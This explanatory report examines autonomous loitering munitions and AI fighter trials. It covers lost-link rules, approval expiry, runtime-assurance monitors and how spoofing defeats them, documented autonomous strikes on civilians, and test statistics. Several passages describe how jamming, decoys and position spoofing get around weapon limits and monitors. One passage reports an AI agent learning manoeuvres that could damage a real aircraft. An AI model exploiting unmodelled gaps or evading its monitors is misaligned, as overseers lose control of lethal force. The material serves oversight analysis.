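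| Wait and try to reconnect | Good when a hill blocks the signal, poor when a jammer stays on | No strike happens without a person | High. A circling drone also uses up its battery and is easier to shoot down |
| Abort, by landing, crashing or disarming | The mission fails, and the army usually loses the munition | No strike happens without a person | Highest, because jamming destroys the munition as well as stopping the attack |
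| Finish an approved attack | High if the approval came before the jamming | A person chose the target but cannot respond to changes | Lower. Jamming pays before the approval but not after it |
| Search for new targets | Potentially the highest, but it depends on the recognition software | Nobody reviews the choice of target | Low. Decoys become a better investment |

A crew can combine these rules. For example, a munition might return if it loses the link before anyone has approved a target. If it loses the link after approval, it might finish the attack when the strike is less than a minute away. Otherwise, it might circle for five minutes and then crash in an empty field that the crew picked beforehand.

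Most of the onboard guidance in Ukraine is limited to finishing an approved attack. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, this was still the only large-scale use of machine vision in the war in August 2026.

The choice of rule probably has less effect on how much an enemy jams than the table implies. Armies also jam to blind cameras, disrupt satellite navigation and stop other drones, so they would keep many jammers on regardless of which rule a particular munition follows.

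### How long an approval stays valid

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a crew launches 100 munitions, each at a target an operator has already approved, and 30 of them keep their link until the strike. A rule to abort when the link is lost would stop the other 70.

A rule to finish the attack lets those 70 continue, but the situation at the target may have changed. The tank may have driven away, its crew may have surrendered, or a bus may have stopped beside it. If such changes happen at a constant rate λ, the chance that at least one has happened after time t is:

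P(changed) = 1 − e^(−λt)

With a rate of 0.05 per minute and a delay of 20 minutes, the chance is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. The table assumes that any link failure happens just after the approval, and that an operator with a working link notices every change and calls off the attack.

| Time from approval to strike | Chance that the target has changed | Valid strikes if munitions abort without a link | Valid strikes if munitions finish the attack | Strikes on changed targets if munitions finish the attack |
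|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5% | 29 | 95 | 3 |
| 5 minutes | 22% | 23 | 78 | 15 |
| 20 minutes | 63% | 11 | 37 | 44 |

With a one-minute delay, finishing the attack more than triples the number of valid strikes but also leads to three bad ones. With a 20-minute delay, most of the strikes are on targets that have changed. Some of those would only waste a munition on empty ground, but others could kill people who were not there when the operator gave approval.

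A commander could therefore give each approval an expiry time. To keep the chance of a change below p, the munition must strike within:

t = −ln(1 − p) / λ

For a 5% limit and the rate above, the approval expires after about one minute. If a bunker's situation changes a hundred times more slowly, its approval lasts about 103 minutes. But nobody knows the true rate for a particular road or village. An enemy who knows the rule can also move as soon as a drone appears. A commander would have to choose a cautious figure from experience and set a shorter time for anything that can move.

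### Five kinds of limit

Expiry times help only when a person has chosen the target. When a weapon searches for targets itself, people set limits on the search instead. This is because, according to a 2021 Red Cross statement, the user of such a weapon "does not choose the specific target, nor the precise time or place" of the attack. The weapon responds to a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target. Rešlová reproduces the statement in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for the Red Cross's online casebook.

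An **area limit** keeps the weapon away from places its commander has not assessed. It is only as reliable as the weapon's estimate of its own position. A cheap inertial sensor, with the accelerometer error in the earlier example, can be 1.8 km off after ten minutes without satellite navigation. To be certain of staying inside a 5-by-5-kilometre square, a munition with that error would have to keep 1.8 km from every edge, which leaves a square of 1.4 by 1.4 km, or 8% of the original area. Spoofing is more dangerous than drift because a munition that does not detect the false position will not add a safety margin.

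A time limit is harder to defeat. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million is off by only 0.05 seconds after 40 minutes, and no radio signal can change it. But if the weapon takes its time from satellites, a spoofer could send a false time and extend the attack. A time limit also does not prevent mistakes made before it expires.

**Target type** is the limit that depends most on the software recognizing objects correctly. Few civilian objects match a narrow description such as "radars transmitting on this frequency", but many match a broad one such as "trucks". A decoy or an adversarial pattern can also make the software misclassify an object, and an enemy could use captured vehicles of a type that the software treats as friendly.

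A limit on the **number of strikes** caps the damage from one repeated error. It works without any communication if each munition carries one warhead and destroys itself when it strikes. A limit of three strikes shared across a swarm is harder to enforce, because jamming may prevent the drones from sharing their strike counts. If ten drones each have a count below three, all ten could strike. It is safer to choose before launch which three drones may strike.

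**Conditions for aborting** cover circumstances the other limits leave out. The crew might program the munition to break off if it detects anyone within 50 metres of the target, if its position estimate becomes too uncertain, or if fog reduces its view. The enemy can trigger some of these conditions deliberately, for example by placing mannequins beside a gun. If the software fails to detect a real person near the target, the 50-metre condition will not stop the attack.

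Several limits together are stronger than one, partly because a smaller area also reduces the chance of recognition errors. Suppose there are four tractors per square kilometre, and the software mistakes 2% of tractors for targets. The chance that it flags at least one tractor is 87% in an area of 25 square kilometres with 100 tractors (1 − 0.98^100), but 33% in an area of 5 square kilometres with 20 tractors. But a single deception can defeat two limits. If false navigation signals cause a munition to drift into the next valley, it will encounter objects that the commander never considered, while its software still places it inside the permitted area.

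### The tank formation that scatters

In Just Security's example, the tanks scatter during the 20 minutes between the scouts' report and the swarm's arrival, so the formation the commander approved no longer exists.

If the tanks drive across country at 20 km/h, each could be up to 6.7 km from where the scouts saw it, anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres. After five minutes, the circle would cover only about 9 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the delay, so launching from closer makes it much smaller.

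A larger circle is also more likely to contain other tanks, including friendly ones. Recognition software can estimate whether an object is a tank of a certain model, but a photograph doesn't show whether the tank belonged to the formation the commander approved. Once the drones hunt for individual tanks across the whole circle, only the type of vehicle connects their targets to the commander's decision. According to Just Security, this would arguably break the chain of human judgment in the original approval. Keeping the drones inside a boundary does not fix this, because the software still chooses the tanks.

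The commander has better options, but each has a drawback. A surveillance drone could follow the tanks from the moment of approval, so that the swarm attacks only tanks that have been tracked without a break. This requires a link to the swarm that survives the jamming, and several surveillance drones if the tanks scatter. The commander could instead restrict the attack to tanks within 500 metres of the original position and order the drones to abort if they find none. This keeps the approval meaningful, but the enemy can escape by driving away. Or the commander could authorise a search for any tank of that model in the larger area from the start. Under the US classification, this would be an autonomous attack, and the commander would have to assess everything else in those 140 square kilometres.

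### How runtime assurance works

Complex software may ignore a limit that its developers meant it to follow. Runtime assurance is a way to enforce a few limits without having to trust that software. It adds a simple monitor that overrides the complex controller when the robot nears a preset limit. Lui Sha and other computer scientists developed an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. For a drone that must stay inside an area, the process has five steps:

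1. The complex controller, which may include an AI model, proposes the next movement.
2. The monitor reads the drone's position and speed, if possible from sensors that the complex controller does not use.
3. The monitor calculates whether a simple backup controller could still keep the drone inside the area if the drone made that movement.
4. If it could, the drone makes the movement. If not, control switches to the backup, which does one thing, such as turning away from the boundary.
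5. Once the drone is well inside the area again, control returns to the complex software.

The switch has to happen early enough for the backup to succeed. A fixed-wing drone that banks at 45 degrees has a turning radius of v²/g, where v is its speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 40 metres per second, that is about 163 metres. If the drone flies straight at the boundary in still air, the monitor must switch when the remaining distance falls to:

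turning radius + speed × delay + position error = 163 + 40 × 0.5 + 30 = 213 metres

Here the delay is half a second, and the position estimate may be wrong by 30 metres. Engineers can test this calculation far more thoroughly than they can test an AI model, because it uses only a few numbers. They can sometimes prove mathematically that the drone will stay inside if the assumptions hold.

The US Air Force has used a related system since 2014 to stop F-16s from flying into the ground. Here the complex controller is the pilot. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the pilot does not pull up in time, the system rolls the aircraft upright, climbs and returns control to the pilot.

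A monitor can enforce a maximum speed, a minimum height, an area, a deadline or a maximum number of weapon releases in the same way. It can also keep a warhead disarmed unless the drone is in a permitted area at a permitted time. But the guarantee depends on accurate sensor readings. If spoofing shifts the drone's measured position by 500 metres, the monitor will calculate correctly but turn the drone around up to 470 metres outside the real boundary.

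If an armed robot can adjust the risk it accepts during a mission, as Sofia and colleagues propose, that adjustment must not change its weapon limits, because limits that the controller can raise do not constrain it.

A monitor can enforce a boundary by measuring distance and applying a formula, but it cannot judge whether a person is a lawful target. No sensor measures whether someone is a fighter, a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender. That depends on their behaviour, their surroundings and what has just happened. To check the AI model's answer, the monitor would need its own way to recognise people and interpret what they are doing. That would make it another complex model with similar weaknesses, and engineers could not verify it as they can a boundary check.

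Designers can give the monitor a cruder rule, such as never firing when a thermal camera shows a person-sized heat source within 50 metres. This may prevent some deaths, but it replaces the legal question with a simpler one. It would forbid some lawful attacks and miss a civilian behind a wall.

### Weapons that have acted without an operator

Weapons of this kind have existed for decades, but the evidence for particular attacks varies greatly. The table shows the reported roles of people and software in choosing targets in five cases.

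| Weapon | What people set beforehand | What they left to the software |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | An area to search for radars | Which radar to attack, and when |
| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | Unknown | Possibly the choice of vehicles or fighters |
| V2U in Ukraine, since 2025 | Stored images of the terrain, and presumably the types of target | Possibly the choice of vehicles and people |
| Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut, 2024 | An area | What to attack inside it |
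| Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | A particular petrol station and a type of object | Which object to hit |

The clearest case is Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that Just Security dates to the early 1990s. Troops fire it from the ground into a target area, where it can stay for up to nine hours, according to an article from The Verge in Rešlová's collection. It scans for emissions from air-defence radars and dives onto any radar it detects. The long wait matters because radar crews often switch off their sets to avoid such weapons.

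Harpy's manufacturer calls it an autonomous weapon. Analysts do not seriously dispute how it works. They disagree mainly about the label, since a definition broad enough to include Harpy might also include a landmine. Harpy's target profile, a radar signal, is unusually strict. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher, told The Verge that an AI system might mistake a child for a soldier, but a child walking down the street will not have a high-powered radar in a backpack. However, a radar signal does not show who is standing next to the radar.

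The **Kargu-2** case is much less certain than many headlines suggested. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that combat drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 hunted down convoys and retreating fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity". That statement describes how the weapons were set up, without identifying any attack in which a Kargu-2 chose a target by itself. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

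In the panel's report, the words "these suffered significant casualties" follow a mention of Pantsir air-defence systems and evidently refer to them, though The Verge took them to mean Haftar's troops.

In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, a Turkish official joined the manufacturer in rejecting the account, saying that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for the final order. Both had reasons to deny it, but the panel published no evidence that would settle the matter. An observer on the ground could not have settled it either because, as Kallenborn noted, a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or its software is controlling it.

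There is more physical evidence about Russia's V2U, the munition that Ukrainian intelligence says can select its own targets. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Ukrainian specialists took apart recovered examples and found a good camera, an Nvidia computer module and a drive that could hold images of the terrain. Russia was using 30 to 50 of them a day by mid-May 2025, according to the Ukrainian drone specialist Serhii Beskrestnov.

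The V2U also has a mobile-data link, through which a pilot can fly it manually, so the hardware alone does not show whether a pilot or the software chose a given target. Beskrestnov described an attack that May in which seven V2Us formed a circle over the village of Velykyi Burluk, then dived at vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. He believed the drones had detected the vehicles and people on their own. If he was right and the targets were civilian, Long War Journal suggests two explanations: the software could not tell military targets from civilian ones, or its makers had chosen to make it treat civilian vehicles as targets because soldiers often use them.

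Evidence for the test near Bakhmut comes mainly from one man, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He told New Scientist in 2026 that Ukrainian forces had sent out ten quadcopters in a "Terminator Mode" about two years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying that the drones had no connection or video and that "everything it sees will be killed". Piloted drones later inspected the area, and the reported result was "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

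No one watched the strikes, so the deaths are inferred from what the later flights found. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and officially prohibits AI in the last stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy sells drone technology and may benefit from the story. But he was admitting, at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, to something his own government forbids, so he is less likely to have invented it entirely.

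On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, aged 19, 41 and 48. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent it to that station, and its software was supposed to find the propane tanks there. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching them. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

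The evidence that no operator was in control is strong but mostly indirect. Meduza reported that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Molniya drones from these attacks had cameras and Nvidia modules but no antennas for contact with an operator. Ukrainian experts said they had read the unencrypted code on a module and seen what it was trained to recognise. Nvidia confirmed the type of module from photographs. But The New York Times photographed the wreckage of two other drones, not of the one that killed the three people.

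Nobody could stop the drone described in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), but it might not count as autonomous under the US definitions. If the operators chose the propane tanks at one station, those tanks could count as a "specific target group", and the drone would be semi-autonomous. If it would have attacked any propane tank it passed, it would be autonomous.

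Armies are also acquiring weapons with such abilities in large numbers. Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornet munitions at targets inside Russia in about three months, Rozouvan reported in September 2026 (*Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The Hornet's optical system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, but this does not show that the munitions chose their own targets in those strikes. Ukraine has acknowledged testing AI that selects targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Meduza.

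### Whether prior authorisation is enough

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) argues that a person who authorises an attack before launch can exercise all the judgment needed. He imagines a missile with an AI seeker in an air battle where communications have failed. A commander has authorised the use of force, and an operator launches the missile. It then finds and attacks an enemy aircraft, and nobody can overrule it. He points out that existing radar-guided missiles work in much the same way. The new one has a smarter seeker, but the commander remains accountable for both.

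The comparison is persuasive for a missile with a short flight but weaker for a munition that searches for 40 minutes. If an area changes at an illustrative rate of 0.05 times per minute, the chance that the commander's knowledge of it is out of date is about 5% after one minute and 86% after 40. A long search also gives the software many more objects to misidentify. The new weapon therefore differs from the old one in how long it searches as well as in having a smarter seeker.

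Horowitz accepts that the setting matters, and expects autonomous weapons to work best in "cleaner" environments. He thinks it is easier to show that software can recognise ships or aircraft than that it can judge whether a particular person is a combatant. He regards an autonomous tank as one of the hardest weapons to build and test, and would expect people to oversee it closely.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that authorisation before launch leaves a gap in responsibility. Once a drone is jammed, only earlier human decisions can count towards liability, and the people who made them may never have seen the target. International criminal law generally requires intent, so prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills someone unforeseeably. He wants a binding treaty, with liability for the companies that build such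 weapons.

His main example does not fit the argument well. He writes that the operators in Zaporizhzhia chose "a target category, not a victim", but according to published accounts they also chose a particular petrol station in a city. Anyone who attacks propane tanks there should expect to endanger people nearby, with or without AI. Investigators could ask who picked the station and why. Velykyi Burluk would be a better example, if software did choose the market, because it is unclear what any person decided in that attack.

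His argument is stronger for errors that people could still have corrected. A pilot with a video link over Zaporizhzhia might have seen the building or the civilians and turned away. Prior authorisation can establish who is responsible for an attack, but it cannot replace a person who can react to something new. Horowitz writes mainly about responsibility, so he does not answer this objection.

Authorising an attack in advance is a reasonable form of control when the flight is short, the target is military by nature and no civilians are present. An attack on a warship at sea can meet all three conditions. A search for trucks or people near a town meets none of them, and tighter limits on area and time would reduce the danger without removing it. Commanders cannot always know whether these conditions hold, particularly if their latest images of the area are old.

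It is also hard to check afterwards whether the limits worked. Small Wars Journal warns that a weapon without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, and a munition usually destroys its own records when it explodes. At the launch site, a force could at least keep a copy of the area, time limit, target types and lost-link rule it loaded into each weapon. Investigators could then see what the commander had authorised, though not what the weapon's camera saw.

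## Testing a robot that an enemy will try to defeat

A commander who sets an area, a deadline and a lost-link rule needs evidence that the robot will obey them. The commander also needs to know how often the robot's software picks the wrong target, and how much that error rate rises when an enemy interferes. Testers gather this evidence in stages, from computer simulations to records of real use.

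### Four stages

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The software controls a virtual robot, often millions of times | Whether the design works, and how it copes with rare combinations of conditions | Anything the programmers left out |
| Controlled trial | The real robot carries out planned tasks while staff stand ready to take over | Whether the hardware behaves as the simulation predicted | Surprises, and opponents who adapt |
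| Operational test | Ordinary troops use the robot while an opposing team tries to defeat it | Whether a typical unit can do its job with the robot | Methods the opposing team lacks or did not think of |
| Monitoring after fielding | The force records failures in real use | Whether performance is changing, for instance because of a new jammer | Failures that leave no record |

Engineers usually simulate in two steps. They first run the control software with a virtual aircraft or vehicle. Then they connect the robot's real computer to the virtual world, which can reveal problems such as the computer being too slow. Simulation is the only stage where they can run millions of trials, but a simulated enemy does only what its programmers expected.

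Controlled trials add real hardware but remove most surprises. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) sets out the conditions for a flight test with a lead aircraft and a wingman. The flights are in daylight and clear weather. The team plans every scenario, scripts some, and simulates each one first. If anything unforeseen happens, the human pilots take over and end the test. These precautions protect the crews but exclude most of what an enemy would do.

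In an operational test, the opposing team decides when to jam and where to put decoys. The test is most informative if the team can also take a robot apart beforehand and change its methods between rounds. DARPA's SABER exercises do something similar with research vehicles. Such a test can reveal weaknesses but can't show that a robot has none. If the team finds none in two weeks, the testers know only that the robot withstood that team and its equipment for that long.

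Monitoring works best when units pool their records. Suppose a type of drone normally fails on 10% of its missions, and a new jammer raises that to 20%. An army that collects reports from 200 missions a week would see about 40 failures instead of 20, a rise that would hardly ever happen by chance. A unit that flies ten missions a week would see about two failures instead of one, but it would see two or more in about a quarter of weeks even without the jammer.

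### What a perfect record proves

Suppose a robot fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, testers set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

The result is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. To show that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 trials, testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure. The shortcut overestimates this bound when there are few trials, so the table uses the exact formula.

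| Trials, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure raises the number of trials required from about 3,000 to about 4,700. A robot that is good enough can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the allowed rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

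Few weapon programmes can run thousands of live trials. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes a test aircraft that made 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target in eight flights. At that rate, 3,000 intercepts would take about 890 flights.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule assumes independent trials. If testers run 100 trials at each of 30 sites, and the robot either always works or always fails at a given site, they have 30 independent results instead of 3,000. The upper bound is about 10%, not 0.1%.

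It also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which an enemy can prevent. The drone that overlooks trucks under netting in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary scenes has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 random trials without an error. The testers would then correctly conclude that it errs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary scenes. But an enemy could raise the error rate to 10% by staging the scene, which is a hundred times the upper limit the testers found.

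With 30,000 random trials, the testers would have a 95% chance of encountering the error. They could then fix it, but the enemy might find a rarer one. An opposing team that searches for weaknesses is a better use of the money, although its results do not give a failure rate. Testers can instead report how much time, money and inside knowledge the team needed to defeat the robot.

Finally, the rule assumes that the robot stays the same. After an update, the old trials are evidence only about the previous version, unless engineers can show that the update did not affect the result. A force that updated its software every week and wanted fresh evidence for the 1-in-1,000 standard each time would need about 430 successful trials a day.

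### The X-62A fighter trials

The US Air Force and DARPA took AI pilots through the first two stages with the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified for research. In August 2020, an AI agent, a program that chooses its own actions, defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), agents from four developers then flew the X-62A in December 2022, using simulated weapons against simulated opponents. The programme skipped a planned phase with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more. The team had no major problems but found some differences from the simulations.

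Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* gives an example of what a simulation can leave out. The AI taught itself in "billions" of simulations that had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, so it could win with manoeuvres that might have damaged a real aircraft. Engineers added the limits before the live flights.

The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* (2024) reports that engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that they could load changes while the aircraft waited to take off, and that the crew could switch between versions of an agent in the air.

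In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the two safety pilots in the X-62A could disconnect the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

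If 1,200 miles per hour was the two aircraft's closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in little more than a second. The safety pilots could not have been the only safeguard against a collision. The agents also had "safety trips", software limits to prevent collisions, dangerous manoeuvres and unauthorised weapon use. These serve much the same purpose as runtime assurance.

An official in the programme's video said the AI had not violated any training rules. The Pentagon also credits the team with new ways to test whether agents obey safety and ethical requirements, such as avoiding collisions and keeping a clear line of fire. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes the Pentagon as saying the team did this "in advance of formal verification methods", which prove mathematically that such software behaves correctly.

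The trials are good evidence that a team can test AI in a fighter without losing the aircraft, but much weaker evidence of how reliable the AI is. Officials kept the results of the dogfights secret. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 flights before the dogfights, while Defense One and DefenseScoop include the dogfights in the 21. Either way, the number is small. Even if one version had made all 21 flights without a pilot taking over, the upper bound on the takeover rate would be 13% per flight. No version had a record that long, because the agents changed almost daily. For a version that flew once without a takeover, the bound would be 95%.

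The X-62A tests also lacked real-world sensors, contested environments and non-cooperative adversaries, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The human pilot in 2023 could manoeuvre unpredictably, but only within training rules that protected both aircraft.

Later trials filled some of these gaps. In September 2024, pilots deliberately tried to push the X-62A past its safety limits, and the software kept the aircraft within them at all 14 test points, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026). Because humans were flying, the results concern the limits and not an AI pilot. By the exact formula, 14 successes leave an upper bound of 19% on the failure rate, but these tests are better evidence than 14 routine flights would be, because the pilots were trying to break the limits.

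Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes trials in April 2026 in which an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept an airborne target. These appear to be the same trials as Lockheed Martin's 27 intercepts. They included the sensor that had been missing, but a target aircraft is much easier to intercept than an enemy who jams the sensor or releases decoys.

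DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had also flown a converted standard F-16, whose pilot can take back control with one switch. James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, said "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in war and how far people could trust it.

### Recertifying only what changed

Armed forces keep aircraft and ships for decades but want to update their software within days. Sofia and colleagues give the example of a system certified in 2025 that will need to run AI models trained on data from 2040. If each update required recertifying the whole machine, even a fix written in an afternoon would take months to reach troops.

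The researchers propose incremental certification, which examines only what a change affects. In outline, it works like this:

1. Developers divide the software into modules with documented connections.
2. They link each safety claim to the modules and test results that support it.
3. When a module changes, they trace which claims depend on it.
4. They gather new evidence for those claims and keep the rest, and a person takes responsibility for the decision.

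After a drone gets a new recognition model, the old evidence that it can tell a tractor from a tank no longer holds. Engineers must retest that ability and any software that uses the model's output, such as a program that ranks targets. The old evidence that the drone stays below its maximum speed may still hold.

The X-62A team worked in a similar way. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the safety trips let the team update an agent and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems. Because the safety trips protected the aircraft, the team did not have to prove each new agent safe from the beginning. The kit for standard F-16s also leaves the aircraft's core software unchanged. But such safety trips mostly protect against crashes and rule violations, so they don't show whether a new agent would attack the right aircraft.

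Incremental certification is harder for AI models than for conventional software. Developers who retrain a model to recognise a new decoy may also change how it labels buses, and nobody can predict this by reading the code. They would have to retest the whole model, even after a small update. Modules can also affect one another indirectly. A recognition model that needs more computing power might slow the steering software, even though nobody changed the steering. An enemy may look for these interactions, for instance by spoofing a drone's position and showing it a decoy at the same time.

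A more basic problem is certifying a machine in the first place, which must happen before anyone can update it. Valpiani said in the 2024 video that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems. Sofia and colleagues say existing safety frameworks do not account for the unpredictable ways AI components fail. Their timetable places a demonstration of incremental certification between 2027 and 2029.

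### Testing the people in charge

A weapon can pass its own tests even if its operators would never notice its mistakes. Testers can check whether they would by planting errors in an exercise and recording what the operators do.

Testers can start by measuring how long operators take to notice an error and comparing that with the time available. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute. Averages can hide crews that are too slow. If the typical crew noticed a planted error in 20 seconds but one in five took more than a minute, the average might look acceptable even though the slower crews would have fired before noticing the error.

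Testers can also count how many wrong recommendations operators refuse. They need to count refusals of correct recommendations too, because an operator who refused everything would get a perfect score on the first measure. If a crew refuses all of 60 wrong recommendations, the upper bound on the rate at which it accepts wrong ones is about 5%. A system that is wrong 2% of the time would have to make 3,000 recommendations to produce 60 wrong ones, so testers will want to plant extra errors. But frequent errors would probably keep the operators unusually alert. For a realistic figure, testers could spread a few planted errors over routine shifts without telling the crew when to expect them.

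The third measure is how long a stop command takes to reach the robot under jamming. Suppose the ground station repeats the command every second and the jammer blocks 80% of the messages at random. The chance that at least one of k messages gets through is:

P(received) = 1 − 0.8^k

That gives 59% after four messages and 96% after 14. A munition flying at 40 metres per second covers 560 metres while the station sends those 14. Testers should count a command that arrives after impact, or never arrives, as a failure, because averaging only the successful commands would leave out the cases that matter most.

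Operators can prevent a wrongful strike only if all three steps succeed. If they notice 90% of errors in time, decide to stop the attack in 90% of those cases, and get the command through in 60% of those, they prevent about 49% of the wrongful strikes (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6). Testers should run the steps together, because jamming that delays the stop command may also ruin the video operators need to notice the error.

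Some research measures trust instead. In DARPA's programme, researchers used sensors in the cockpits of small jets to record pilots' physiological responses and find out whether the pilots trusted an AI to handle a dogfight while they managed the wider battle. Such data could show that a pilot is too nervous to use the AI, but not whether the pilot would catch its mistakes. A pilot who trusts the AI completely may be less likely to catch them.

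Tests could also help settle how much human control hurts performance in combat. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, argued in December 2023 that people could supervise AI in air combat but would lose if they tried to intervene, because the AI reacts so much faster. Testers could run the same engagements with and without human approval and compare the losses and the number of attacks on wrong targets. The effect could depend on the mission, since a delay that loses a dogfight might not matter in an attack on a bridge.

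### The Pentagon's test office

In 1983, Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees operational tests of US weapons and reports to Congress each year on the problems it finds. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any work that the law did not require.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on June 30. The office went from 126 civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It removed 90 of the 173 programmes on its oversight list, some because they had been cancelled or merged and others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. Even if it added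 none, the number of programmes per civilian employee rose from about 1.6 to 2.8.

The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. One of the gaps in expertise was in electronic warfare, which testers need to understand to judge whether a robot can withstand jamming. A halt to a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

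GAO looked closely at the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track for developing and fielding weapons. Staff at the test office worried that the armed services could use it to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. They gave no example of a service doing so, and they have reason to stress the dangers because their office has just lost most of its civilian staff, though the cuts themselves are not in dispute. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track programmes.

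### How far projects follow the guidelines

GAO's second report, *Artificial Intelligence*, appeared on October 14, 2026 and covers what the department calls Responsible AI. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for it, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included software that recognises targets automatically.

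| Question | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Did any requirements match the tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will someone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | Six said yes, four said no |

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the survey ran from June to August 2025, so some answers may be out of date. GAO warned that the sample does not represent the department, which had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share from 12% to 74%. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage and that the tenets are not binding rules. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI"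 aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

The findings on staff and organisation do not depend on the sample. The division responsible for the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were still unfinished.

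Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps could not use the Responsible AI tools on classified systems. The Air Force said contractors' proprietary models came with too little information about their data and algorithms. A tester who cannot inspect a model can only study its inputs and outputs, which makes it harder to predict which attacks might succeed.

### Speed and caution

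Hegseth said the cuts to the test office would save $300 million a year and remove redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force on a wartime footing. In a speech that month, Hegseth complained that its staffing and committee cycles took months or years. He argued that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as its makers intend.

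There is a serious argument for shorter testing. A drone that spends a year in testing may be obsolete when it arrives, and soldiers may die because they didn't have it.

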